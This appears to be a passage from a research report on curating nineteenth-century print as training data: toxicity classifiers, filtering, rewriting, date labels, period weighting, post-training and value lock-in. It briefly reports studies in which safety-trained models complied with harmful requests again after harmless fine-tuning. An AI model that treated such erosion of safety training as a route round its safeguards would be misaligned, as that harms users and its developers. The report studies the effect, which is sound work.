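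Clarke and colleagues did not test pretraining, where there is reason to expect a different result. GPT-4.1 had learned a great deal about the nineteenth century before fine-tuning, so a few hundred bird names could shift it towards an existing persona. A model in pretraining is still learning what nineteenth-century writing looks like.

The training examples also differ. In fine-tuning, the old names appear as the assistant's own answers, in a small, uniform set that the model sees last. A general shift towards the past fits all of them. In pretraining, the model has to predict old books mixed with far more modern text. A general shift towards 1838 would worsen its predictions of modern web pages, so training would discourage it. The model can predict both better by using old-fashioned language only where the context calls for it.

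The amounts of old text in fine-tuning and pretraining are not comparable either. The 600 archaic examples were the whole training set in one version of the experiment and about 3% of it in another. The 3% is close to the share of old print in some general corpora, but the same share does not have the same effect in a short fine-tuning run as in pretraining. Pretraining models on different amounts of old print and testing them on moral questions would settle the point.

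The results are more directly relevant to post-training. If a few hundred examples can change a finished model's persona, the modern conversations used to turn a vintage model into a chatbot might also change its moral answers, even if those conversations never mention morality.

The contrast effect also suggests how a general model could keep old views without normally showing them. The distinctive spelling, vocabulary and subjects of old books could serve the same role as the name Michael, while modern text on the same subjects provides the contrast. The model might then express old views when a question is written in an old style, and modern views otherwise. The Polish models' antisemitic continuation of a period phrase is consistent with this, though they had almost no modern text to provide a contrast. To find out what a general model has learned from old print, a developer should therefore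 ask each moral question in both modern and period wording, and compare the answers with those of a model trained without the old text.

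## Ways to handle dated moral views in training data

Libraries that release old print mostly leave offensive passages in and let developers decide what to do about them. A developer can remove the passages, rewrite them, label them with their date and source, change how much text each period contributes, or train on everything and rely on post-training to correct the model. Common Corpus addresses this problem in old print, but the evidence on how each option affects a finished model is indirect because it comes from experiments with modern web text.

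### Two policies for releasing old text

*American Stories*, a dataset of 65.6 billion tokens from US newspapers, keeps terms and views that readers may find offensive, because removing them would spoil it for research on how language and attitudes changed. Because of this content, the paper recommends against training generative models on the dataset. Yet it also suggests using the text to further pretrain a large model, to improve its grasp of historical English, and to train a "historically-oriented language model". The warning probably concerns chatbots for the general public, but the paper does not make that distinction. The dataset's licence allows anyone to train generative models on it.

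Harvard's team warns users about offensive content but does not advise against training. Lowry-Duda and colleagues prefer marking text to rewriting or removing it. But their annotations don't cover moral content, so a developer who wants to treat a defence of slavery differently has to find it first. In the Boston newspapers, Cargnelutti and colleagues flagged words that appear on lists of terms about race, ethnicity, immigration and citizenship. They call the matches "naive" and warn against using them to infer what kind of text a passage is.

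If a library annotates passages that express dated moral views, developers can still choose to keep or delete them, which they couldn't do if the library had already deleted them, but annotation leaves most of the work to the developers.

### Finding the passages with a classifier

In *Toxicity of the Commons*, Arnett, Jones and colleagues (2024) first tried an existing toxicity classifier on samples from Common Corpus. The classifier, which was trained on modern web text, gave very high scores to harmless passages. On a scale from 0 to 1, it gave 0.99 to some verses from Deuteronomy about food laws and tithes, and the same score to a newspaper report of a man who cut his mother's throat. It gave 0.97 to a French text about inscriptions on church bells that was full of capital letters and OCR errors.

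On the web, capital letters and words such as "hate" and "kill" often appear in abuse, so a classifier learns to treat them as signs of abuse. Old newspapers use the same words to report crimes and wars. Arnett and colleagues suspect that the Bible passage scored high because its archaic language was unlike the classifier's training text. One verse, which lets the Israelites sell foreigners meat they may not eat themselves, could offend a strict reader, but it is much milder than the worst abuse on the web. Word lists fail in a similar way. In one set of old newspapers, "bitch" always meant a female dog or another animal.

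The team therefore built Celadon, a classifier for old text. People scored about 15 passages by hand, and the researchers used these to choose a language model and refine its instructions. Llama 3.1 matched the human scores better than GPT-3.5 or Claude 3 Haiku. Llama then scored 2 million passages from 13 collections in nine languages, and the team trained Celadon, a much smaller model, to imitate those scores. On one graphics processor, Celadon scored 100,000 passages in 5 minutes, while Llama needed almost three and a half hours. At those speeds, scoring Harvard's 1.39 billion paragraphs would take Celadon about 48 days and Llama more than five years, if the paragraphs are about as long as the test passages.

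Celadon rates each passage from 0 to 3 in five categories: race and origin, gender and sexuality, religion, disability, and violence. A 0 means that the passage mentions stereotypes or violent acts objectively, if at all. A 1 means that it implies a bias, a 2 that it states one clearly, and a 3 that it promotes hatred, exclusion or violence. The human scorers disregarded slurs so that the scores would depend on a passage's meaning instead of single words.

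Most of the 2 million passages scored 0 in every category. To keep these from dominating the training data, Arnett and colleagues trained Celadon on 640,808 passages, about half of which had at least one score above 0. (Langlais and colleagues later gave the number of training passages as 2 million, the size of the whole annotated set.) The table compares Celadon's scores with Llama's on passages that Celadon had not trained on. The paper prints the same heading over all five sets of results, so the table here assigns category names in the paper's usual order.

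| Category | Accuracy | Accuracy of always answering 0 | Weighted accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race and origin | 95.1% | 93.4% | 73.4% |
| Gender and sexuality | 95.5% | 92.7% | 71.4% |
| Religion | 93.1% | 87.8% | 72.9% |
| Disability | 98.5% | 97.9% | 69.7% |
| Violence | 79.9% | 63.8% | 74.5% |

The third column uses the share of 0s in the training set, which should be close to the share in the test set. A program that always answered 0 would come close to Celadon's accuracy in most categories, so Arnett and colleagues prefer weighted accuracy. This measure apparently gives the four possible scores equal weight, in which case guessing would get 25%. Celadon's weighted accuracy shows that it is useful but often wrong.

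Both measures also compare Celadon's scores with Llama's rather than with human scores. If Llama mislabels a sarcastic editorial from 1850, Celadon learns the same mistake and the measures count it as correct. Only the hand-scored passages link the scores to human judgment, and those came from US newspapers, so nobody knows how well the scores match it in the other eight languages. A curator could find out by having fluent readers score a few hundred passages in each language.

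About half of the training passages had at least one score above 0, and roughly 70% of those (about 36% of all passages) had a violence score above 0. Arnett and colleagues note that Llama was very sensitive to any description of a violent event. A passage can therefore be flagged for describing a battle without expressing a moral view, so a developer looking for dated views should use the other four scores separately.

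### What Common Corpus does with flagged text

Arnett and colleagues add up the five scores, for a maximum of 15, and treat the passage accordingly.

| Total score | Treatment |
|---|---|
| 0 to 3, with no single score of 3 | Keep the passage unchanged |
| 3 from one category, or 4 to 6 | Llama 3.1 adds a content warning |
| 7 or more | Llama 3.1 rewrites the passage |

The warning explains, in the same language as the passage, why the content may be harmful. The prompt omits the category Celadon flagged so that Llama assesses the passage independently. If Llama finds nothing wrong, the passage keeps a note saying so.

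Because the scores are added and two categories can contribute at most 6 points, Llama will rewrite a passage only if it scores above 0 in at least three categories. An article that argues for white supremacy and nothing else would score 3 and get a warning. One of the hand-scored examples is a newspaper item that uses a slur and predicts that a Black candidate will not get his seat in Congress. It scored 3 for race and 0 for gender, religion and disability, so even the maximum score for violence would leave it below the threshold. A curator who cares most about strongly expressed views should use the highest single score instead of the total.

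Arnett and colleagues chose lenient thresholds because they considered overcorrection almost as harmful as undercorrection. Langlais and colleagues describe the pipeline as a filter for the public-domain text in Common Corpus, but they do not say how many passages received a warning or a rewrite. Rewrites must be rare, since they require three categories. Arnett and colleagues did not train a language model on the treated text, so its effect on a model's moral answers is unknown.

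### Removing passages

The simplest treatment is to delete every passage that scores above a chosen threshold. The threshold greatly affects how much text is deleted. About a fifth of the 2 million annotated passages had at least one score above 0, but in every collection, at most 3% of passages scored 3 in any given category.

In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) tested removal and several alternatives on modern web text. They scored the text from 0 (safest) to 5 (least safe) and pretrained 1.7-billion-parameter models on different versions of it. All the models had safety post-training. The team then trained them briefly on harmless maths problems, because even such training can weaken safety behaviour. The table shows how often the models complied with harmful requests afterwards. From the third row on, each version adds something to the one before.

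| Pretraining text | Harmful requests the model complied with |
|---|---|
| Raw web text | 38.8% |
| Only text rated 0 | 43.8% |
| With rewritten versions of text rated 1 to 3 | 33.6% |
| With dialogues that refuse harmful requests | 25.1% |
| With moral lessons | 20.0% |
| With warning tags in unsafe text | about 8% |

Training on the safest text alone made the model comply more often. Maini and colleagues explain that a model trained without harmful text cannot learn how to respond to it. The safest text was also a smaller and less varied selection, which could account for some of the difference. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) cites similar findings from 2023, in which filtering out toxic text made models worse at recognizing toxicity and at answering questions in most subject areas.

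Maini and colleagues tested requests for help with activities such as fraud and hacking, and a model's responses to these may have little to do with the views it expresses on race or women. Removing offensive passages from old print also removes the facts they contain. An 1870s newspaper editorial against Black voters may be one of the few records of a local election. A model trained without such editorials would learn less about the election and might also describe the period as more tolerant than it was.

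### Rewriting passages

Maini and colleagues prompted a small Llama model to rewrite the moderately unsafe text, keeping the facts, explaining why the content was sensitive, and making every sentence safe to read on its own. Adding the rewritten text lowered compliance from 43.8% to 33.6%. A model generated the refusals and moral lessons in the table from the most harmful passages, so they teach a response to those passages and do not preserve their content.

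Rewriting can remove and distort historical details, as one of the paper's examples shows. The original is a web page about a postcard of the 1920 lynchings in Duluth, Minnesota. It describes two Black victims still hanging and a third on the ground, and adds that such postcards were popular souvenirs. In the rewritten version, a child asks a parent about an old picture of "some people hanging from trees", and the parent explains that people did hurtful things long ago, often because of racism. The excerpt printed in the paper omits the place, the year and the souvenir trade. It also adds trees, which the original does not mention. The mob in Duluth hanged the men from a lamppost.

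This is the same kind of fluent error that language models make when they correct OCR text, and it is just as hard to detect. Rewriting can also reverse a passage's meaning. Arnett and colleagues found that when a text consisted only of a toxic belief, Llama turned it into an argument against that belief. If the rewritten text keeps its original date, a model trained on it gets false evidence of what people wrote at the time. A curator who rewrites text should mark the new version as modern and keep the original. Rewriting by a modern model defeats the purpose of a vintage model because it is a form of temporal leakage.

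### Labelling text with its date and source

A label states where a text comes from, for example "editorial, Richmond newspaper, 1858". The model then learns to predict the text given the label:

p(text | date, source)

Without labels for when and where each training document was written, a language model learns only p(text), the overall probability of a text, and has to infer the period from the wording. Labels give it a direct way to connect a view with the time and place where people held it. When someone uses the finished model, the developer can supply a current date. Common Corpus already records the year each document was created, so adding date labels would take little work.

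The label has to recur throughout each book, though. Harvard's volumes average about 231,000 tokens, and many models process text in stretches of about 8,000 tokens during most of pretraining. If the label appears only at the start of a book, about 28 of every 29 stretches will lack it. Repeating a 20-token label in every stretch solves this and adds only 0.25% to the text. The developer should also leave some text unlabelled so the model works normally without a label.

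The evidence for labels comes from research on harmful content. In the *Safety Pretraining* experiment, tags produced the largest single improvement. Maini and colleagues inserted copies of a special warning token at random places in unsafe text, totaling 5% of its length. The tags also allow a search method that, at each step, discards the half of the continuations most likely to lead to a warning token. It matters that the model learns the labels early, because it complied with about 30% of harmful requests when the team used the tags only after pretraining, compared with 8% when they used them during pretraining.

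Other results are less consistent. Li and colleagues tested two older methods that attach a toxicity rating to each text. On one test, the average toxicity of the model's output fell from 41.4 out of 100 to 22.0 with the first method and 19.0 with the second. On another test, it fell only from 31.2 to 28.3 and 30.1, respectively. Maini and colleagues also cite a 2023 study by Korbak and colleagues, in which small models pretrained with labels based on human preferences produced less toxic text than models given corrective fine-tuning.

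Unlike all these labels, a date does not separate harmful text from harmless text. Abolitionists and slaveholders both published in 1858, so a date label can teach a model that people disagreed, but not which side a modern reader would consider right. Labeling the source helps tell the sides apart, but post-training still has to teach the model which views to favor. Wrong catalogue dates would teach false connections between text and period, and the bird-names experiment suggests that a date label could trigger a whole period persona.

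### Changing the weight of each period

A developer can also change how much each period contributes, without judging any individual passage. If period i has Tᵢ tokens and a weight of wᵢ, then

share of period i = wᵢTᵢ / Σ wⱼTⱼ

where the sum runs over all periods. With a weight of 0.5, the model trains on half of a period's text. With a weight of 2, it goes through all of that text twice.

A developer might want to reduce the spike that Cargnelutti and colleagues found in Harvard's books from 1880–1919. If the volumes with usable dates are of average length for the collection, they contain about 168 billion tokens.

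| Period | Tokens | Share at full weight | Share with 1880–1919 at half weight | Share with 1880–1919 at quarter weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before 1820 | 7.3 billion | 4.3% | 5.9% | 7.3% |
| 1820–1879 | 59.3 billion | 35.2% | 48.3% | 59.2% |
| 1880–1919 | 90.9 billion | 54.0% | 37.0% | 22.7% |
| 1920–1929 | 5.2 billion | 3.1% | 4.2% | 5.2% |
| 1930 and later | 5.6 billion | 3.3% | 4.6% | 5.6% |
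| Usable text | | 168.4 billion | 122.9 billion | 100.2 billion |

Halving the spike's weight removes 27% of the text and raises the share from before 1880 from 40% to 54%. At quarter weight, that share reaches two-thirds. Slavery was legal in the United States for most of that earlier period, so reducing the spike to avoid dated views could make the views in the training data more dated.

Moving the mix towards the present instead means giving more weight to the 1920s. For the decade to make up 20% of the text, with everything else unchanged, it would have to supply about 41 billion tokens. It has only 5.2 billion, so the model would train on the same books almost eight times and might memorize them.

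The undated books weaken the effect further. They make up 32% of the collection, or about 80 billion tokens, and a developer cannot weight them by year. If they have the same mix of periods as the dated books and stay at full weight, halving the weight of the dated books from 1880–1919 cuts that period's share of the total to 44% rather than 37%.

Weighting by date is also an imprecise way to change moral views, because it reduces a suffragist's pamphlet as much as the sermon against it. Weighting by source would be more precise. A developer could, for example, repeat the few surviving Black newspapers and leave the rest unchanged. Either method would have a small effect on a general model. In a training set of 14 trillion tokens, halving the spike would reduce the share of Harvard's dated books from 1.2% to 0.9%.

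### Relying on post-training

The remaining option is to train on the old text and correct the model afterwards. In practice, developers combine post-training with some filtering. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Beam's developers removed duplicates, sexual content and sensitive personal information from the pretraining text, then trained a separate version of the model for safety and used it as one of two teachers for the final model. Filters for sexual content and personal data would miss a polite defence of colonial rule, so post-training would have to deal with it.

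Li and colleagues found that including some bad text in training can make this correction easier. They trained models with 1 billion parameters on a fixed amount of clean web text plus varying amounts of posts from 4chan, an anonymous forum known for abuse. The posts made up between 0% and 25% of each model's training data. The table gives the average toxicity of the models' output on one test, on a scale from 0 to 100, after various corrections.

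| Correction | Clean text only | With 10% forum posts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 |
| Prompt that asks for respectful output | 32.1 | 29.1 |
| Training on example answers | 39.3 | 37.6 |
| Training on preferred and rejected answers | 38.9 | 27.5 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 |

Steering shifts a model's internal activity away from the direction that represents toxicity while the model generates text. Adding forum posts to the training data made the uncorrected model more toxic but made the corrected models less toxic. Steering helped most when forum posts made up about 10% of the training data, and it helped less at higher shares.

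Li and colleagues explain this with a measure they call entanglement. If each concept i has a direction vᵢ of length 1 in the model's internal space, then

entanglement of i = max |vᵢ · vⱼ|

over all other concepts j. A value near 1 means that some other concept lies along almost the same line, so pushing the model away from i also disturbs j. In a very small test model, the entanglement of a rare pattern fell as the researchers added examples of it. A model that has learned from more toxic text may likewise represent toxicity more separately, so that steering can suppress it with less damage to other abilities.

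This result may not hold for old print. Forum abuse looks very different from ordinary web pages, but a nineteenth-century argument against votes for women can be polite and well written. A model may have no distinct direction for such views, and an automatic toxicity scorer might not flag them. The experiment also used small models and only two training runs for each mix.

The evidence that post-training alone does not last is stronger. Immediately after safety training, all of Maini and colleagues' models refused nearly every harmful request, whatever text they had learned from. After the maths training, the model pretrained on raw web text complied with 38.8% of them. Its post-training had evidently suppressed the behaviour without removing it. *RealToxicityPrompts* (2020) similarly found that further pretraining on selected text made models less toxic when they wrote freely but did not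 stop toxic answers to some prompts. Li and colleagues measured toxicity right after correction, so their models might also have relapsed after further training.

Arnett and colleagues argue for starting with the data because the risk is greatest for models with public parameters, which anyone can train further. A company that offers its model only through its own website can also check the output and update the model.

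### Choosing by use

A general assistant gets most of its text from sources other than old print, so its developer can remove a few old passages with little loss, and users will expect present-day moral judgment. Historians need the original wording and the full range of opinion, including what a safety filter would delete.

Choosing how to handle dated views is hardest for languages with little modern text. Harvard's collection covers about 250 languages, but only 82 of them have 30 volumes or more. Deleting a fifth of the text in one of the other languages could remove material that a developer cannot replace. The tools are also weakest for these languages. Celadon was built on nine European languages, and a model that writes a language badly cannot be trusted to rewrite text in it.

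The recommendations below are judgments based on the indirect evidence above, since none of these experiments compared all five options on old print.

| Use | Treatment of old text | Main risk | What to test |
|---|---|---|---|
| General assistant | Keep most of it, with date and source labels. Remove passages that openly promote hatred, after checking a sample by hand. Add safety post-training. | Old views return after further fine-tuning or in response to old-fashioned prompts. | Moral questions in modern and period wording, before and after harmless fine-tuning |
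| Model for historians | Keep the original wording and label it. Use weights to strengthen thin decades and rare sources. Keep post-training light. | Users mistake one group's view for the view of the whole period, or post-training adds modern opinions. | Whether answers fit the requested date and kind of writer |
| Language with little modern text | Keep nearly everything and label it. Give modern text more weight, within the limits of repetition. Have fluent speakers write post-training examples. | The model presents old views as current because it has few modern examples. | Answers on contested subjects, judged by fluent speakers of different ages and backgrounds |

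## Whether curators should correct for the era of the text

The disagreement over whether curators should change a collection's balance of old and new text is partly about facts, such as how much a small share of old print affects a model. It is also about values, such as whose writing deserves more weight, which experiments cannot settle.

### A surplus that nobody chose

Harvard's books cluster between 1880 and 1919 because of what the library bought, when Google scanned it and what US copyright still covered at the time. Nobody decided that a model should learn more from 1900 than from 1950. If the mix makes a model more likely to repeat the period's views on race or women, it harms people today through an accident that a curator could have corrected. Arnett and colleagues do not expect any method to rule out offensive output completely, but they defend cleaning the data on the grounds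 that every such effort makes offensive output less likely.

The mix of eras in digitized print is an accident, which is a good reason to examine it but does not tell a curator what should replace it. Giving every decade equal weight would favor books from decades with fewer volumes in the collection. Among Harvard's dated volumes from 1820 to 1919, it would cut the share from 1880 onwards from 61% to 40% and make each book from the 1820s count about five times as much as one from the 1900s. Weighting decades by how many people were alive, or by how many books publishers sold, would produce different mixes. The choice depends on what a training set ought to represent, which is a question of values.

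Opponents of correction can reply that old print is too small a share of most training text to matter, and that post-training may determine most of the values users encounter. This reply is reasonable for a large company's assistant. It is weaker for models trained on Common Corpus, where old print makes up almost half the text, and for any model that other people will train further, since that can erode its safety training.

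### What removal would cost

A historian may want a model to explain how a respectable newspaper defended slavery in 1858, and a teacher may want it to recognize the same reasoning in a modern speech. A model never trained on such writing will probably do both badly, though the best evidence for this comes from web text, where filtering made models worse at recognizing toxicity.

Filters also fail to distinguish describing a prejudice from sharing it. Frederick Douglass's 1845 account of life in slavery describes whippings and quotes slaveholders. A filter for violence and slurs would probably flag it sooner than a calm essay defending slavery. Arnett and colleagues cite research on web data in which blocking pornographic sites also reduced the amount of LGBTQ+ text and of text in African American English. A curator who filters old print to protect a group may therefore delete much of what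 its members wrote.

Labelling old text and giving it less weight in training answers much of this objection, because the text is kept but has less influence. *American Stories* also suggests putting old newspapers in a database that a model searches when it answers a question. The model can then quote an editorial with its date and source without having been trained on it. It would still need some training on old prose to interpret what it finds. For a general assistant, a modest amount of labelled old text and a large searchable archive might be a better compromise than including all the old text or removing it, but this is an untested guess.

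### How libraries handle harmful language

Libraries faced this problem long before AI developers did, and Harvard Library keeps the text and adds context. Lowry-Duda and colleagues apply the same policy to Harvard's books as training data, borrowing some wording from the library's statement on harmful language. They warn users about offensive content, and they add that nobody assembled the collection to give a balanced view of any topic and that collecting is "not always neutral".

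Librarians often reuse catalogue descriptions from the people who created the material, and some standard subject terms are outdated or offensive. If a developer used old subject headings to label training text, the labels would attach past cataloguers' prejudices to the books, including books that argued against those prejudices. Labels based on publication date and type are safer.

A library's warning works because a reader can see it and knows who wrote the book and when. A statement on a dataset's web page has no effect on a model trained only on the text files. The model can also repeat an author's opinion in a new sentence without the author's name or the date. So a developer who wants to follow library policy has to put the context in the training text itself.

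A library that lends a racist tract does not endorse it, but a company that sells an assistant is arguably responsible for the advice the assistant gives. The library's reasons for keeping everything apply fully to archives and to models built for historians, but only partly to general assistants.

### Today's views as the standard

A curator who corrects old moral views has to correct them towards some standard, usually the views of the present. *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe* (Williams, 2015) gives two reasons to distrust present views.

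One of Williams's arguments is that nearly every known society has committed grave wrongs that many of its members sincerely thought acceptable. The Romans considered themselves civilized because they had abolished human sacrifice, yet they kept slaves and crucified people. Williams doubts that the present generation is the first to avoid such wrongs, especially since its parents grew up when people took racial segregation for granted.

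The other reason is arithmetical. Suppose that someone is 95% sure that each of 15 current practices, such as the American rate of imprisonment, is not a moral catastrophe. If the 15 judgements are independent, the chance that all of them are right is

0.95^15 ≈ 0.46

so at least one is more likely than not to be wrong. Williams considers this estimate conservative, because a full list would be longer and some of the possible errors exclude each other. (Punishment cannot be both too harsh and too lenient.) But moral errors can also share a cause. If all 15 judgements stood or fell together, the chance of any error would be only 5%, so the result depends heavily on how a person's moral beliefs are connected.

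Williams is writing for people who believe in objective moral truths. A moral relativist, who thinks there is no morality beyond the views of individuals and societies, will reject both arguments. The relativist also cannot call the views of 1880 objectively mistaken, but can still want to keep them out of a chatbot because they would hurt its users.

The historical argument does not give old views any special authority either. Its premise that past errors include slavery already relies on present moral judgement. The argument is a reason to doubt some of today's views, but not to think that the views of 1880 were better.

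### Value lock-in

If today's views do contain serious errors, a widely used technology could make them harder to correct. Philosophers call the extreme case value lock-in. William MacAskill popularized the idea in the 2022 book *What We Owe the Future*, which uses the British campaign against slavery as a central example. According to HistPhil's *New Works in the Field* (2023), MacAskill sees the campaign as one of the most important changes of values in history and studies it to learn what leads people to widen their moral concern. MacAskill also argues that slavery might never have ended without the early abolitionists. If so, a technology that fixed the values of 1750 could have made slavery permanent.

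MacAskill thinks artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do, could be such a technology. Overcoming Bias' *MacAskill on Value Lock-In* explains that this is because people can copy software exactly, so an AGI could outlast any machine it runs on and keep the same values.

In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill cites Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman's definition of global value lock-in as the point after which powerful actors hold only a few of the many values they might have adopted before, and are very unlikely to adopt any others. This could happen without a dictator. The physicist Max Planck suggested that science advances as older scientists die and younger ones with better views replace them. MacAskill speculates that moral progress may work the same way, which would require newcomers who do not simply inherit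 their elders' views. If people can choose the values of the AI systems they create, they may lose this source of change.

In ProgressGym, Qiu and colleagues apply the argument to existing language models. They argue that models learn present-day biases from web text and from the human ratings used in post-training, then reinforce those biases in their users.

Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, turned this feedback into a mathematical model. One AI and N − 1 users try to estimate an unknown number. The users make their own noisy measurements, report their beliefs to the AI, and receive its summary of everyone's beliefs. Each user treats the summary as new evidence, although it partly repeats what that user reported earlier. The group settles on a false answer if

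(N − 1) × λ₁ × λ₂ > 1

where λ₁ is how much the AI trusts each user and λ₂ is how much each user trusts the AI. The left side measures how much a piece of evidence has grown, across the whole group, after one trip to the AI and back. Above 1, the repeated evidence outgrows the new measurements, and the group becomes ever more certain of an early error. With 100 users, any trust above a tenth on both sides is enough. That does not make lock-in inevitable in large groups, since people tend to give each opinion less weight as a group grows.

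The evidence from real conversations is mixed. Qiu and colleagues analysed 837,989 conversations between users and ChatGPT models over about a year. The variety of moral, political and religious concepts in users' messages fell over time for GPT-4 but rose for GPT-3.5. At all three model updates they could test, the trend in variety turned downwards. When they tracked the most active users individually, all six measures pointed to a loss of variety after updates, but only two were statistically significant. They call the evidence preliminary and do not know why the drops occurred. In their simulation, 100 artificial users converged on extreme opinions, but one small model played every user and the adviser, so the result is weak evidence about people.

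None of this research tested old print, but it suggests that old print has one advantage. A newspaper from 1880 contains no opinions that its writers picked up from a chatbot, so it is independent of the feedback loop. It may still be wrong about most of what a modern reader would want to know.

The research also suggests how to correct a collection without making the correction permanent. Williams recommends policies that are easy to reverse, such as laws that expire unless legislators renew them, and cites the Corwin Amendment as a warning. Congress passed it in 1861, and if the states had ratified it, it would have stopped the federal government from abolishing slavery. A curator can follow this advice by keeping the unfiltered text, publishing the filter's rules and setting a date to review them. These steps answer much of the lock-in objection without requiring a chatbot to defend the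 views of 1880. They do not help if every developer uses the same filtered copy and never returns to the original.

### Who decides what counts as progress

ProgressGym proposes to counter lock-in by training models to follow, and even anticipate, moral progress. Qiu and colleagues define moral progress as improvement in a society's moral beliefs and practices, such as the abolition of slavery. They also call their approach "strictly value-neutral", with no prior assumption about the direction of progress. These two statements are hard to reconcile, because calling a change an improvement requires a standard.

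The scoring rule shows which standard they use in practice. For two of ProgressGym's three tests, a model's score at each step is

score = Σₘ maxₖ≥ₘ sₖ

where sₖ is the similarity between the model's values and those of century k, and m runs over the nine centuries from the thirteenth to the twenty-first. Similarity to the last century counts in all nine terms, while similarity to the first counts in only one. A model that matches the twenty-first century perfectly scores 9. A model that matches the thirteenth perfectly and every later century at 0.5 scores 1 + 8 × 0.5, or 5.

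The rule treats later values as better, without naming any particular belief as right. If the twenty-first century had brought back slavery, a model that shared that century's values would still score 9. The rule may be a workable stand-in if values have improved on average over these centuries, but the data cannot establish that moral claim. The rule also makes the present the best available standard, which is odd for a project meant to guard against present errors.

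Qiu and colleagues acknowledge that much moral progress seems to have come from new concepts, which are hard to predict by extending old trends. They suggest that AI could help with moral philosophy by reasoning about what is right instead of forecasting what people will believe.

In a passage in Crooked Timber's *On What We Owe the Future, part 6* (2023), MacAskill avoids naming the correct values. He would rather remove the risk of lock-in altogether, but if it is coming anyway, he prefers values that are "open-minded, ecumenical, and morally exploratory". The post objects that he pays too little attention to conscience. Some people also reject open-mindedness as a value. Someone who believes that God has already settled the main moral questions will not regard an exploratory model as neutral.

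Curators have to choose a standard, but they can apply it more firmly to some subjects than to others. They run little risk of error in treating the defence of slavery as wrong. But thoughtful people still disagree about euthanasia and the death penalty, so removing one side's old arguments would mean taking a position in the dispute.

### Correcting within a period

Weighting text by date reduces the influence of a century's dissenters along with everyone else's, so it may be fairer to give more weight to dissenters and to writers whom publishers mostly excluded. MacAskill's view that moral progress needs "morally motivated heretics" supports this, since the heretics' writing shows how people argued against slavery when most of their neighbours accepted it.

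Deciding who counts as a dissenter is difficult. Crooked Timber's *On What We Owe the Future, Part 2 (some polemic)* criticizes MacAskill for singling out Benjamin Lay, an early Quaker abolitionist, and never mentioning Toussaint Louverture or John Brown, who fought slavery by force. A curator who looks for dissent in print will tend to make the same selection, because pamphleteers left more text than rebels did and the rebels' enemies wrote much of what survives about them.

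Who counts as a "dissenter" also depends on hindsight. Many eugenicists of 1910 saw themselves as reformers ahead of their time. A curator who gives extra weight to abolitionists but not to eugenicists applies a present-day standard, even if it is the right one. Choosing authors from groups that publishers excluded, whatever the authors' opinions, depends less on hindsight. But it will also bring in opinions the curator dislikes, because people in those groups disagreed with one another as much as anyone else.

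What survives sets a harder limit. In statistics, the usual correction for an unrepresentative sample is to weight each item by

w = 1/p

where p is the chance that it got into the sample. If one group's views had a 1 in 1,000 chance of reaching print and surviving in a collection, and another's had a 1 in 10 chance, each text from the first group should count 100 times as much. But nobody knows these chances for nineteenth-century print. As Qiu and colleagues point out in ProgressGym, unbiased estimates from a biased sample are impossible without a model of how the sample arose. For people who had no chance of publishing, p is zero and no weight can help.

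To raise the share of Yiddish items in the Boston newspapers from 1.2% to 10% with everything else unchanged, a developer would have to train on each of them about nine times. *American Stories* has no Yiddish items to repeat because it left out foreign-language newspapers, which standard OCR software read poorly. It also classified 26 million of 438 million blocks of article text as illegible, and found that illegibility varied by place and period. Better OCR could recover some of this writing, which would help a model more than training on the same few papers again.

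Surviving texts by excluded people may not represent the rest of their group. Most enslaved people who published before the Civil War had escaped or otherwise gained their freedom, and abolitionists often helped them into print. In the 1930s, a federal project interviewed more than 2,000 formerly enslaved people, most of whom had never published anything. The interviewers were mostly white, which probably affected what people were willing to tell them. A developer can add these interviews to the training data of a general model, but not to that of a vintage model with a 1930 cutoff.

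Giving more weight to excluded writers seems fairer than giving less weight to a whole century of text, but it can correct only a small part of the imbalance. Spending money on scanning and transcribing neglected papers would probably achieve more.

### Which disagreements evidence could settle

| Question | Kind | What would help to settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Does a small share of old print change a general model's moral answers? | Fact | Pretraining otherwise identical models with and without it |
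| Does removing old prejudice make a model worse at recognizing it? | Fact | Testing those models on old arguments and modern versions of them |
| Do chatbots narrow their users' views? | Fact | Randomized trials, which Qiu and colleagues propose in *The Lock-in Hypothesis* |
| Should decades, books or people count equally? | Value | Argument about what the collection is for |
| How much historical accuracy is worth a risk of harm to users? | Value | Argument, with evidence about the size of the harm |
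| Could today's moral views be seriously mistaken? | Value | Moral argument, and agreement on whether moral truths exist |

Curators can disagree even when they accept the same measurements. Suppose a filter removes 90% of the openly racist passages in a collection, along with 5% of the articles from Black newspapers. One curator may accept that loss to protect users, while another may refuse to delete any more writing by people whom publishers had already excluded. A more accurate filter would make the choice easier, but curators could still disagree about which of its remaining mistakes to accept.
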